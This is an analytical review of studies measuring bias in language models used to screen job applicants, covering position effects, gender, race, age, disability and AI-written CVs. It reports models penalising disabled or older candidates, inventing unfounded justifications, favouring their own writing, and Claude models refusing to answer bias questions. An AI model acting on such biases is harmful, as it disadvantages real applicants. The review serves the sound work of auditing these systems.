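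Over both orders, she wins 53.8% of the time. The impact ratio rises from 0.32 to 0.86, which is enough to pass the four-fifths test, even though her name adds as much to her score as before. Being listed first has the same effect here as a 0.3-point difference in merit.

Across all four levels, Cohen's h was between 0.46 and 1.03 for position and between 0.11 and 0.22 for sex, depending on the model. Sex had a larger effect than position only for Claude 3 Haiku on the best CVs, where the model chose women 71% of the time and the first candidate 55% of the time.

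Some of these differences between women and men may come from particular names. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%), although both are common names for white American men. In groups of three, it chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, against an expected 32 each. Differences between the CVs attached to the names may explain part of this gap, so the direct comparison of Christopher Taylor and Andrew Harris is better evidence.

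Yin and colleagues used only four women's names and four men's in the pairs, so a bias against one name could look like a bias against a whole sex. Rozado used 110 first names for each sex, which makes this much less likely.

### Separating preference from position

Running both orders makes it possible to estimate the two effects separately. Gondara and colleagues did this with models that compared two answers on a scale from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). A preference for an answer follows it when it moves to the other place, while a preference for a place doesn't. If q is the preference for an answer and b is the advantage of coming first, the two results are:

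original order = q + b

reversed order = −q + b

Suppose a model favours Emily by 1.2 points when she is listed first and James by 0.4 points when he is. Half the difference between these margins, (1.2 − 0.4)/2 = 0.4, is q, the model's preference for Emily's application. Half their sum, (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8, is b, the advantage of being listed first, which is twice as large as q.

Gondara and colleagues used 500 answers per model and compared each with a reference answer to the same question:

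| Model | Preference for the answer (q) | Advantage of coming first (b) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.52 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −0.07 | +0.89 |

The negative values of q are expected because the reference answers were better than average. DeepSeek and Qwen moderately favoured the second answer, while Nemotron strongly favoured the first, and its preferences barely correlated with answer quality. Position bias therefore persists in some 2026 models.

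DeepSeek and Qwen almost always rated an answer and its exact copy as a tie. But they favoured the second answer when the two differed, so a test with identical candidates can miss position bias.

In hiring, q combines the effect of the name with the effect of the CV under it. Separating the two effects takes four prompts. In the table, n is the preference for Emily's name over James's, and d is the preference for the logistics CV over the university one.

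| Listed first | Listed second | Margin for the first candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Emily, logistics CV | James, university CV | d + n + b |
| James, logistics CV | Emily, university CV | d − n + b |
| Emily, university CV | James, logistics CV | −d + n + b |
| James, university CV | Emily, logistics CV | −d − n + b |

The average of all four margins is b. Subtracting the average margin when James comes first from the average when Emily comes first, then halving the result, gives n. The top two rows, a simple name swap like Rozado's, are enough to find n but not to separate d from b.

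The method assumes that the steps on the scale are equal and that the effects add together. It also needs a margin, which a forced choice doesn't provide. An auditor can repeat each prompt and use the logarithm of the odds that the first candidate wins in its place.

When GPT-4o-mini chose between good CVs, it picked the first candidate 40.6% of the time if she was a woman and 6.2% if he was a man. The log odds are −0.38 and −2.72, which gives a q of 1.17. Without position bias, women would have won about 76% of choices instead of 67%. This estimate is rough because it pools four occupations. The calculation isn't possible for the weak CVs because the first candidate never won.

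### Raising the temperature

At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so position can hide a slight preference completely.

Yin and colleagues propose repeating the comparison at a higher temperature. The added randomness sometimes overcomes the effect of position, more often in favour of the candidate the model prefers. They call a preference fragile if position hides it at temperature zero but it appears at a higher temperature.

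Each model made 600 comparisons at each quality level, at a temperature of 1. Significant preferences appeared in eight of 12 tests with colours and five of 12 with CVs. In the clearest case with CVs, Llama 3 8B chose one of two mediocre CVs 66% of the time. Position bias could therefore make a model choose the CV it would otherwise have rejected, as well as break ties.

More randomness doesn't always help, though. With the same bonuses as before (0.1 points for a woman's name and 0.3 for first place), Emily's share of choices rises and then falls:

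| Standard deviation of the noise | Emily wins, averaged over both orders |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| 0.1 points | 53.8% |
| 0.2 points | 58.1% |
| 1 point | 52.8% |

A temperature of 1 was also too low to change GPT-4o-mini's choices between weak CVs. Some reasoning models don't let the user change the temperature.

Yin and colleagues also suggest treating a strong preference for the candidate listed first as a sign that both candidates are good. This would need to be calibrated separately for each model, since GPT-4o-mini chose the first of two good CVs 23% of the time and Llama 3 8B chose it 83% of the time.

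### How a fixed order creates a disparity

Suppose a model has no preference between women and men but picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time, as Rozado's models did on average. An employer lists applicants by date of application, and the man comes first in 75% of mixed pairs. Men then win

0.75 × 63.5% + 0.25 × 36.5% = 56.8%

of the choices, and women win 43.2%. The impact ratio is 0.76, the same as in Rozado's main experiment, except that men are now ahead. Swapping the names in each pair would show that the model isn't responding to them. The employer's own records would still show a disparity.

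Order can still bias the result when every pair is compared, if the same candidates are always shown first. Gondara and colleagues ran tournaments that compared each pair of answers once, always in the order of the original list. That order was almost unrelated to quality, so in groups of four, an impartial process would pick each position about 25% of the time. Nemotron picked the first answer on the list 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek picked the last one 44.6% of the time.

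### Eight CVs in one prompt

In 2024, three Bloomberg journalists had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank eight nearly identical résumés for each of four jobs. Each résumé had a name associated with a different group (Black, white, Hispanic or Asian women or men). They shuffled the résumés and ran each ranking 1,000 times, so an impartial model would have put each group first about 12.5% of the time. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes their conclusion that GPT-3.5 favoured some groups enough to fail benchmarks for job discrimination.

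In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner tested the published counts for statistical significance. GPT-3.5's choices differed significantly from chance for HR specialists and financial analysts, but not for software engineers or retail managers. GPT-4's choices didn't differ significantly for any job. Despite the paper's title, these results support Bloomberg's finding for GPT-3.5 in two of the four jobs.

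The two analyses' results for software engineers are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg reported that Black women's names ranked first 11% of the time, 36% less often than those of the best-performing group. That group must therefore have ranked first about 17% of the time, which would be very unlikely by chance in 1,000 rankings. The analyses may have used different data, or one may contain an error.

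Comparing the lowest of eight groups with the highest can also exaggerate a disparity. Even with 1,000 rankings, an impartial model would produce a ratio below 0.8 between the two more than half the time.

*GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) turned Bloomberg's experiment into a standard test of gender bias called *HiringBloomberg*. According to its documentation, each prompt contains eight CVs, all under names associated with the same race. A second prompt keeps the CVs in the same order but swaps the women's and men's names. The candidate named first in the model's answer counts as the winner.

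This design favours neither sex if a model always picks the candidate in the same position. But position bias can still pull the result towards 50%, so an even split doesn't rule out a preference for one sex. Pikuliak tested 12 models and found that they did relatively well at decision-making, with occasional discrimination in settings such as hiring. The hiring test covers only four jobs and uses few CVs.

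Ranking may also amplify weak signals other than sex. When Hoffmann and colleagues moved from scoring one freelancer to ranking three, names, education and the prestige of past employers all had more influence. The results for education and employers are preliminary and have the same weaknesses as the comparison for names.

Long lists may also make it harder for a model to match each CV to the job. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that common ways of encoding word order weaken the connection between distant parts of a prompt, so the last CVs are less strongly connected to a job description at the top. It proposes encoding each CV as though it came directly after the job description.

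### Adding a candidate who shouldn't matter

No published experiment appears to have put a matched woman and man in lists of different lengths while keeping everything else the same. Bloomberg's test with lists of eight and Rozado's test with pairs used different models, CVs and names, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of list length.

A researcher could start with a choice between Emily and James, then repeat the prompt with one, three and eight other applicants added, and check whether the odds of choosing Emily over James change. Luce's rule predicts that they won't. Ten applicants can appear in 3,628,800 orders, but rotating one list through ten prompts is enough to put each applicant in every place once.

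The closest evidence comes from Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two candidates with opposite strengths, then added a third. For a nursing job, the candidates had these years of experience:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
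| C (added later) | 2 | 5 |

Adding candidate C, who is worse than A on both counts, helped A beat B even though it gave no reason to prefer A. Averaged over all orders, the equivalent of candidate A gained in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. When the weak candidate was instead clearly worse than B, B generally benefited. Psychologists call this the attraction effect and have found it in human recruiters too.

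This pattern can't arise if each candidate has a fixed score plus noise, because a new candidate could then only take choices away from the others. In this hiring decision, the new candidate changed how the model weighed the first two against each other. The evidence covers only two older models and very simple candidates, and it concerns qualifications, not names.

Valkanova and Yordanov also varied the candidates' sex by using "his" or "her". With GPT-3.5, the weak candidate helped the stronger one only when both were the same sex. In two of the six jobs, adding a weaker man reduced the chances of a better-qualified woman. GPT-4 showed no consistent pattern across jobs.

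Even a model that ignores sex could favour the larger group in this way. If most applicants are men, a strong male applicant is more likely than a strong female one to appear alongside someone similar but slightly worse. Valkanova and Yordanov note that the resulting advantage could look like unequal treatment of women and men.

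## Does scoring candidates one at a time remove the disparity?

Scoring candidates one at a time doesn't reliably remove the disparity. It removes position bias and stops one candidate from affecting how the model judges another. But to choose anyone, the employer still has to apply a cut-off or rank the scores, which puts the candidates back in competition. The outcome then depends on the employer's rule as well as on the model. When researchers tested the same Singapore CVs with both forced choice and individual scoring, the gap between the best- and worst-treated groups was about the same.

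### The same CVs in both formats

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on CVs without names. They took 100 job descriptions from Singapore and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one CV for each. Every CV had a few deliberate weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, so that scores could rise as well as fall.

The researchers then added a section on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that hinted at the candidate's ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and gender (male or female), giving eight groups. One version for a Chinese man listed Mandarin, a robotics club and building custom PCs. One for a Malay woman listed Malay, traditional dance and performing at weddings. With five versions for each group plus the original CV, there were 41 CVs per job and 4,100 in total.

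In the comparison, a model received a CV with the added section alongside the original and could answer A, B or tie, so the choice was not forced. It judged each pair in both orders. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so a model unaffected by the section would give every group a win rate of 50%.

In the scoring test, the models rated each CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers shortlisted every CV that got the highest score for its job. They measured how often each group's CVs reached that score, which they call the top-score rate. Ideally, all 41 versions would tie and every group would have a rate of 100%.

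Tan and colleagues summarised each model's results with two measures, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

gap between groups = highest group's rate − lowest group's rate

distance from the ideal = |average rate − ideal rate| / ideal rate

The table shows the averages across the 18 models, with and without a request for a short explanation.

| Format | Gap between groups | Distance from the ideal |
|---|---|---|
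| Comparison | 0.065 | 0.201 |
| Comparison, with explanation | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| Scoring | 0.063 | 0.702 |
| Scoring, with explanation | 0.072 | 0.759 |

The gap between groups was nearly the same whether candidates were compared or scored one at a time. Without explanations, the 95% intervals were about 0.04 to 0.09 for comparison and 0.05 to 0.08 for scoring, so the gap could still be modestly larger in either format.

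Equal gaps don't necessarily mean equal bias, because a win rate and a top-score rate measure different things, but both can be roughly converted into impact ratios. The average top-score rate was about 30%, so a gap of 6.3 points means rates of around 33% for the best group and 27% for the worst, a ratio of 0.81. In the comparisons, the average win rate against the original CV was about 60%, so a gap of 6.5 points means rates of around 63% and 57%. The Bradley–Terry formula implies that the best group would then win about 57% of direct comparisons with the worst, a ratio of 0.76. These figures pool very different models, but they don't suggest that either format is much fairer.

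Scoring produced a more consistent gender gap than comparison did. When the models scored the CVs, men's versions ranked above women's in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. In the comparisons, men's versions ranked higher among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but lower among Malay and Indian ones. Chinese men came first on average in both formats. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

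The gap between groups depended more on the model than on the format. Averaged over both formats, it ranged from 0.031 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.120 for Gemma 3 12B.

### A demanding ideal

Scoring does much worse on distance from the ideal, at 0.702 compared with 0.201, though much of that difference may come from how the measure works.

A distance of 0.702 means that CVs with the added section reached the top score only about 30% of the time. To reach the ideal, a model has to give all 41 versions the same score. If it gives one version a 73, perhaps because of a hobby, and the other 40 a 72, those 40 miss the top score by one point.

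Scoring candidates one at a time can produce a large distance from the ideal even if the model has no preference between groups. Suppose a model gives each version of a CV a 73 with a probability of 10% and a 72 otherwise, regardless of group. At least one version will get a 73 for almost every job, so any given version reaches the top score only about 11% of the time, and the distance from the ideal is 0.89. If the model compared pairs of versions using the same scores, it would tie 82% of them and favor each group equally often in the rest, so the distance would be zero.

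Wins and losses can cancel out across comparisons, but a top-score rate can't go above 100% to make up for the times it falls below. A model that answered at random would therefore have a perfect distance of 0 on comparisons but a distance of about 0.97 on individual scores.

The 0.201 for comparisons reflects the average win rate of about 60% for CVs with the added section over the original without it. It doesn't measure unequal treatment of the eight groups either. The models seem to have favored the extra information, as Chen and Xiao also found when they added a section on community work and interests.

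The large distance for scoring still matters to an employer who interviews only the top scorer, because it shows how often a candidate can lose first place over details unrelated to the job. But it isn't evidence that scoring treats groups less equally than comparison does.

The scoring prompt told the models to use the full range and be precise, which could have made the problem worse. Tan and colleagues repeated the test on four smaller models without that line, then with an instruction to give identical candidates identical scores. The average gap between groups was 0.067 with the original prompt, 0.064 without the line and 0.061 with the new instruction. The new instruction produced few additional ties at the top for GPT-5 mini, whose top-score rate rose only from 6.5% to 7%.

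### Is Mandarin an irrelevant cue?

The added sections are a less clean test than names because some of their contents could matter for the job, as a robotics club may for an engineering post. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole pattern. Chinese CVs had the highest average win rate, followed by Caucasian ones, in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

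That argument is stronger for ethnicity than for gender. Chinese men ranked first in 15 of the 18 models for mixed occupations, 12 for male-dominated occupations, and only 4 for female-dominated occupations. The models may have been matching hobbies to jobs, or following stereotypes about who does those jobs.

The researchers also compared CVs that differed only in an added line listing languages. None of the job descriptions required a particular language, yet the Chinese version had the highest win rate in all four models tested. With GPT-5 mini, it won 89% of the time against a CV with no language line, compared with 76% for the lowest-placed group. With Mistral Small, the gap was less than one percentage point.

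A recruiter in Singapore might reasonably count Mandarin as useful even when the advertisement doesn't mention it, so the gap is weaker evidence of preferential treatment than a gap caused by a name would be. But both formats used the same CVs, so this doesn't undermine the finding that scoring left a gap about as large as comparison did.

### Asking for an explanation

Tan and colleagues tested whether a model is more careful when it has to justify its answers, as employers may want it to. When they asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the verdict or score, all four averages in the table above got slightly worse.

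The individual models didn't move in a consistent direction, though:

| Measure | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison, gap between groups | 9 | 9 |
| Comparison, distance from the ideal | 6 | 12 |
| Scoring, gap between groups | 8 | 10 |
| Scoring, distance from the ideal | 9 | 9 |

None of these splits differs significantly from chance. Tan and colleagues suggest that explanations may amplify bias, which could be true of particular models. For models in general, the evidence supports only the conclusion that asking for an explanation isn't a reliable way to reduce bias.

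### Ranking after scoring

*JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of turning separate scores into a competition. The researchers took 300 real CVs from healthcare, finance and construction, removed the names and made three versions of each, with the line "Gender: Female", the line "Gender: Male" or neither. Ten models scored every version separately from 0 to 10.

The researchers then ranked the three versions of each CV by score, a method they call ranking after scoring. Tied versions share the average of the places they occupy, as in this made-up example:

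| Version | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gender: Female | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| No gender given | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Gender: Male | 8 | 3 |

Ranking the scores this way is selection arithmetic with no possibility of a comparison effect, because the model never sees two versions together.

Wang and colleagues didn't ask the models to rank the versions directly because models often refuse to choose between groups, and a refusal can look like fairness. They cite an earlier test on which Anthropic's Claude models had a bias score of zero because they weren't answering the questions. The models refused almost none of the study's scoring prompts.

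All ten models ranked women's versions higher on average, and for seven of them the difference was significant in at least one industry. For four models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku), men's impact ratio was under four-fifths in at least two of the three industries.

Those ratios are striking because JobFair's method of counting ties is generous to the models. It treats a tie as a success for both sexes. Suppose a model scores the woman's version higher for 30 CVs out of 100, scores the man's higher for 10, and ties the other 60. The result depends heavily on what happens to the ties:

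| Treatment of ties | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count for both | 70 | 90 | 0.78 |
| Split evenly | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |
| Leave out | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |

An employer with one vacancy can't hire both people in a tie, so the real disparity could be larger than the published ratio. But JobFair ranks copies of the same CV, and a small bonus would decide fewer contests between real applicants, whose CVs differ.

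### A cut-off at 80

The effect was much smaller in an experiment with more varied candidates and a cut-off. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) summarises the study, in which An, Huang, Lin and Tai created about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and names chosen to suggest sex and race. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored the CVs from 0 to 100.

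All five models gave women higher scores than men with the same qualifications, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men. The researchers then used GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores to calculate what would happen if an employer advanced every applicant who scored at least 80, which is about 35% of them. The table compares each group with white men.

| Group | Difference in average score | Difference in chance of passing |
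|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 points | −1.4 percentage points |

If 35% of white men pass, then 36.7% of Black women and 33.6% of Black men do. The ratio of Black men's pass rate to Black women's is 0.92, well above four-fifths. A more selective employer would probably see a lower ratio from the same scores. Still, the researchers estimate that differences of this size could affect about 820,000 white women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the US labour force.

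The average gap in scores doesn't fully determine the gap in pass rates. White women's advantage of 0.22 points changed their chance of passing by as much as Black men's penalty of 0.30 points changed theirs. Apart from chance, a likely reason is that the effect depends on how many of a group's CVs score close to the cut-off of 80, where a fraction of a point can decide whether a CV passes.

Averaging across gender can also hide a disparity almost completely. If the groups are the same size, Black candidates as a whole scored only about 0.07 points below white candidates, but Black women had an advantage of 0.16 points over white women and Black men had a penalty of 0.30 points compared with white men. An auditor who compared scores by race alone would miss the penalty for Black men.

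### Opposite gaps in different occupations

Gaps can also cancel out across occupations. *Automating inequality?* (PNAS, November 2026) covers both the writing and the screening of CVs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six language models generate 35,280 CVs across 98 occupations, with gender assigned at random. The average gap between women's and men's screening scores across the sample was close to zero, but women scored lower than men in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones.

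Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, says in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) that the scores differed by about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. In occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the first round of screening was 4.8 percentage points lower. He thinks such opposing gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed, and points out that a model could look fair on average without being fair in any single occupation.

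A 4.8-point difference in pass rates is more serious when fewer people pass. If 50% of men pass, 45.2% of women do, and the impact ratio is 0.90. If only 10% of men pass, 5.2% of women do, and the ratio is 0.52.

Unlike other scores, recommended pay can affect candidates without a cut-off. If an employer offers the salary a model suggests, any gap in the recommendations becomes a gap in the offers. Carrasco Farré puts the average difference in recommended salary at 1.6%, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000, which is far below the real pay gap.

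These results don't fit easily with Rozado's forced choices, in which models chose women more often in all 70 professions. An and colleagues also scored candidates separately and found a preference for women in both male- and female-dominated jobs, so the format doesn't obviously explain the difference. The CVs may be part of the reason. In the PNAS study, the models were given the assigned gender when they wrote the CVs, and a classifier could still identify it 81% of the time after the researchers removed direct references to gender. The design separated the effects of writing and screening, but the screening results also varied by model and by whether the CV stated the candidate's gender or only implied it through a name.

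Telling the models to be neutral barely changed the results. Asking them to favour women overcorrected by more than 20% of the score.

### A shortlist of five

When a shortlist has a fixed number of places, noise matters as well as bias, because a small change in score can move a candidate off the list.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, measured both effects in newer models. They tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol along with JEV and Laya, two decision models of the kind Havinga studied. They used 572 real CVs from 11 occupations, in pools of 41 to 65 candidates per job. Each model answered seven questions about how well a CV matched the job on criteria such as skills and seniority, and a weighted average of the answers gave a score from 0 to 100.

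The researchers added one line to the top of a CV, such as "Gender: Female" or a name, and had the model score it again. They kept the other candidates' scores fixed and checked whether the CV dropped out of the top five. They also scored the unaltered CVs seven times to see how much the shortlists changed without the added line.

| Model | Typical variation in a CV's score between runs | Shortlist places lost in an ordinary rerun | Shortlist places lost after adding a line |
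|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0 points | 0% | 12–24% |
| JEV | 0.5 points | 3% | 0–8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.4 points | 18% | 4–15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.1 points | 30% | 25–50% |

The variation is a standard deviation, and the ranges in the last column cover all the genders, ethnicities and regions of origin tested. With GPT-6.1 Sol, adding a demographic line changed the shortlist no more than rerunning the model did.

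The last two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Every candidate's score can change in an ordinary rerun, but only one changes after an edit. The researchers also compared each rerun's shortlist with one based on the average of all seven runs. A CV that made the top five because of a lucky score may drop out when the model scores it again, whatever the new line contains, so the figures of up to 50% for GPT-6 Luna don't show that it penalised any group.

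Comparing two edits avoids most of this problem. With GPT-6 Luna, adding "Gender: Male" and adding "Gender: Female" each removed 37% of the CVs from the shortlist. With JEV, men's names removed 8.2% (9 of 110) and women's names removed 2.7% (3 of 110). These counts are so small that chance could account for much of the threefold difference.

JEV's average scores give firmer evidence of a slight preference. It scored CVs 0.16 points higher under women's names than under men's, and 0.24 points higher under Black names than under white ones. The largest effect, 0.37 points, came from a line giving the candidate's origin as Africa instead of North America. These differences were statistically significant but tiny, and a typical edit moved a candidate by less than half a place.

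Neither GPT-6 model showed a significant difference between groups in average score. This is reasonably encouraging for GPT-6.1 Sol, but GPT-6 Luna's scores vary so much between runs that the test could easily have missed an effect as large as JEV's biggest. That variation alone gives the average difference between two versions of the 572 CVs a standard error of about 0.24 points (4.11 × √2 / √572).

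Scores can be consistent but still poor. Laya gave identical answers in every rerun, yet almost any added line, including those for the reference groups, moved candidates down the ranking. In a separate test, it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

An employer could make a noisy model's shortlist more stable by averaging several runs. But averaging wouldn't remove a bonus for one group, and with less noise, the bonus would more often decide which of several closely matched candidates got the last places on the list.

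## Does the pattern hold for age, disability and AI-written applications?

Language models also tend to prefer younger applicants, applicants without disabilities and text written by AI, but no study has shown that forced choices amplify these preferences. Only the study of age used both formats, and it doesn't report how widely the ratings varied, which is needed to compare them. The four main studies covered the following:

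| Preference | Choices | Individual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Younger over older applicants | Yes | Yes, in the same study |
| No disability over a disclosed disability | Yes | – |
| A model's own writing over a person's | Yes, and strong | – |
| One AI model's writing over another's | Depends on the models | Yes, in a different study |

### Older applicants

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, before and after post-training. Post-training teaches a base model, which has only learned to predict text, to follow instructions and give useful answers.

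Each prompt contained a job vacancy and two short profiles, and the model had to name the applicant to interview. The researchers changed the name and graduation year on one profile so that the applicant seemed to be either under 35 or over 45. Each version of each model made 121,600 choices across 76 occupations, and the changed profile appeared first in half of the prompts.

Base models chose older applicants 2.1 percentage points less often than younger ones. After post-training the gap was 5.7 points, an increase of 3.6 points (the appendix gives 3.8). A 5.7-point gap implies that the younger applicant would win a direct contest about 55.7% of the time, which puts the impact ratio just under four-fifths. All ten post-trained models favoured younger applicants, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points.

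Graduation year is a less isolated cue than a name because it can suggest career progress as well as age. Each profile listed only one job title, so an applicant who graduated in 1991 might seem to have advanced more slowly than one with the same title who graduated in 2015.

Bone and colleagues then repeated the experiment with individual scoring, in which the model rated one applicant from 1 to 10. Post-training lowered the ratings of older applicants by 0.075 points relative to younger ones. The researchers call this small and similar to the shift in choices, but comparing rating points with percentage points requires the spread of the ratings, and the appendix gives no standard deviation. The formula for turning gaps into selections shows how much this matters:

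| Standard deviation of the ratings | Shift in choices that 0.075 points would produce |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 7.0 percentage points |
| 0.6 points | 3.5 percentage points |
| 1 point | 2.1 percentage points |
| 2 points | 1.1 percentage points |

The two results therefore match if ratings of applicants for the same job have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If the spread is wider, the choices show more age bias than the ratings predict, and if it is narrower, they show less.

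A spread of 0.6 points would be small for applicants with different skills, degrees and job titles. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine other models scored real CVs from 1 to 10, with standard deviations of roughly 1.1 to 2.3 points. If the ratings of these profiles varied that much, selection arithmetic would explain a shift of only 1 to 2 percentage points. This is weak evidence of amplification, because the models and CVs were different and some models give nearly everyone the same rating. The base and post-trained versions could also have different spreads, and the conversion would then need a separate standard deviation for each.

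Post-training may also have made an existing preference more visible. Base models often answer almost at random, which hides their preferences. Averaged across the ten models, the weight on matching skills was 2.3 times as large after post-training, and the age penalty was 2.7 times as large. The two increases are similar, as they would be if post-training had only made the choices less random.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the advantage for women grew only 1.6 times, and the age penalty shrank in two models even though both put more weight on skills. For Olmo 3, Bone and colleagues also tested the stages of post-training separately. In the stage that trains the model on example answers, the age penalty doubled, from 5.1 to 10.1 points, while the weight on skills rose by only half. At least in that model, post-training seems to have changed how much age counted.

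Asking models for their opinions can give the opposite result. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models responded to the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and to the same statement with the groups reversed. Nine leaned towards older workers overall, though mostly weakly. Scores depended heavily on the wording. Mistral Large scored −0.89 with one version and +0.31 with the other, on a scale where negative numbers favour older workers. Such a survey would be a poor substitute for testing actual choices between applicants.

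### Disclosing a disability

Many application forms ask whether the applicant has a disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) tested how the answer affects a model's choice of candidate. They required five older models to pick one of three candidates with the same name, gender and race, and told the models that the candidates had similar qualifications, education and experience. One candidate reported a current or past disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer.

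The test covered 16 occupations, from cashier to data scientist, in fields where disabled and non-disabled people have similar employment rates. The researchers randomized the order of the candidates and averaged the results over three wordings of the prompt. All five models most often chose the candidate who reported no disability. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one with a disability, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse.

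The published chi-squared statistics, which measure how far the choices are from an even split, give a rough idea of the selection shares. With three options,

χ² = N × (3 × (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²) − 1)

where N is the number of choices and the p terms are the three candidates' shares. Kamruzzaman and Kim report about 102,000 samples, and the size of the statistics implies that this is the number for each model. An impartial model would choose each candidate 33% of the time.

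| Model | Estimated share for the candidate with no disability |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85–86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78–80% |
| Mistral 7B | 70–74% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67–72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 49–65% |

The estimates are ranges because the formula doesn't determine how the other two candidates split the remaining choices. If there were 102,000 choices for each wording, the shares would be lower, at most about 64%.

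These disparities are very large, but the three candidates had no CVs and differed only in their answer to one question. As with other choices between near-identical candidates, the shares show the direction of the preference but not its size.

The models' explanations suggest that disability was more than a tie-breaker. When Mistral 7B chose a candidate without a disability for a design job, it explained that he had built a career without needing accommodations and might be more adaptable and confident. None of this was in the profile. The explanation uses the disability disclosure as evidence of how well a candidate would do the job, though a model's explanation may not reflect what caused its choice.

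Kamruzzaman and Kim also tested pairs in which both candidates disclosed a disability and differed only in name and race. Several models had different racial preferences here than when the prompt didn't mention disability. Gemma went from choosing Hispanic candidates most often to choosing white candidates most often, and Llama's preference moved from Asian to Black candidates. If disability took a fixed amount off each score, it would cancel out and leave these preferences unchanged. The effect of race therefore depended on disability, and a single bonus for each group can't describe these models. Individual scores might show the same interaction, so it isn't necessarily caused by comparing candidates.

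Earlier work on disability also used a comparative format. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) had GPT-4 rank CVs with and without disability-related items, such as an award for leadership in the autism community. According to the University of Washington (2024), one of GPT-4's explanations was that the CV with this award had "less emphasis on leadership roles". Written instructions against ableism reduced the bias for five of the six disabilities tested, but the CVs for only three of them then ranked above CVs that didn't mention disability.

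### When a model judges its own writing

Applicants often use a language model to write their CVs, and an employer may use the same model to read them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether this gives those applicants an advantage. The study used 2,245 CVs written by people before such tools became common, and had nine models rewrite the opening summaries. Each model then saw its own summary and the person's summary of the same career, in random order, and had to answer A or B.

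The researchers measured bias as the share of choices that went to the model's own summary minus the share that went to the person's. After they adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, GPT-4o's bias was 82%, meaning it chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The larger models had biases between 67% and 82%. Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 12%, and the smaller 1B version had none.

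GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summary even when human judges preferred the one written by a person.

"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name for this, because the models preferred their own summaries much less consistently when the other summary also came from an AI. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 12% towards its own writing over GPT-4o's. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own about 59% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference. Much of the advantage that AI summaries had over human-written ones could therefore come from a general preference for AI-style prose.

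Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists. Each simulation had five candidates and two summaries of each, one written by the candidate and one by the evaluating model. The model then chose four of the ten summaries. Across 24 occupations, the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than the candidates' own, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

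It isn't clear whether these percentages are relative. If they are, the top figure of 60% means that about 49% of the model's summaries and 31% of the human ones made the list, an impact ratio of 0.63. If 60% is instead the difference between the two groups' shares of the places, the rates were 64% and 16%, an impact ratio of 0.25.

Even the larger of these gaps is smaller than GPT-4o's pairwise choices would suggest. If all the candidates were equally good and each AI summary had ten times the strength of a human one, Luce's rule would give the AI summaries about 3.5 of the four places. The larger gap corresponds to 3.2 places and the smaller to about 2.5. The gaps are probably smaller because each pair described one person, while the shortlist had five people with different careers, so writing style mattered less.

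The researchers tried two ways to reduce the bias in paired comparisons. One was an instruction not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI wrote the CV. The other was a majority vote among the evaluator and the two smallest Llama models, which had little or no bias.

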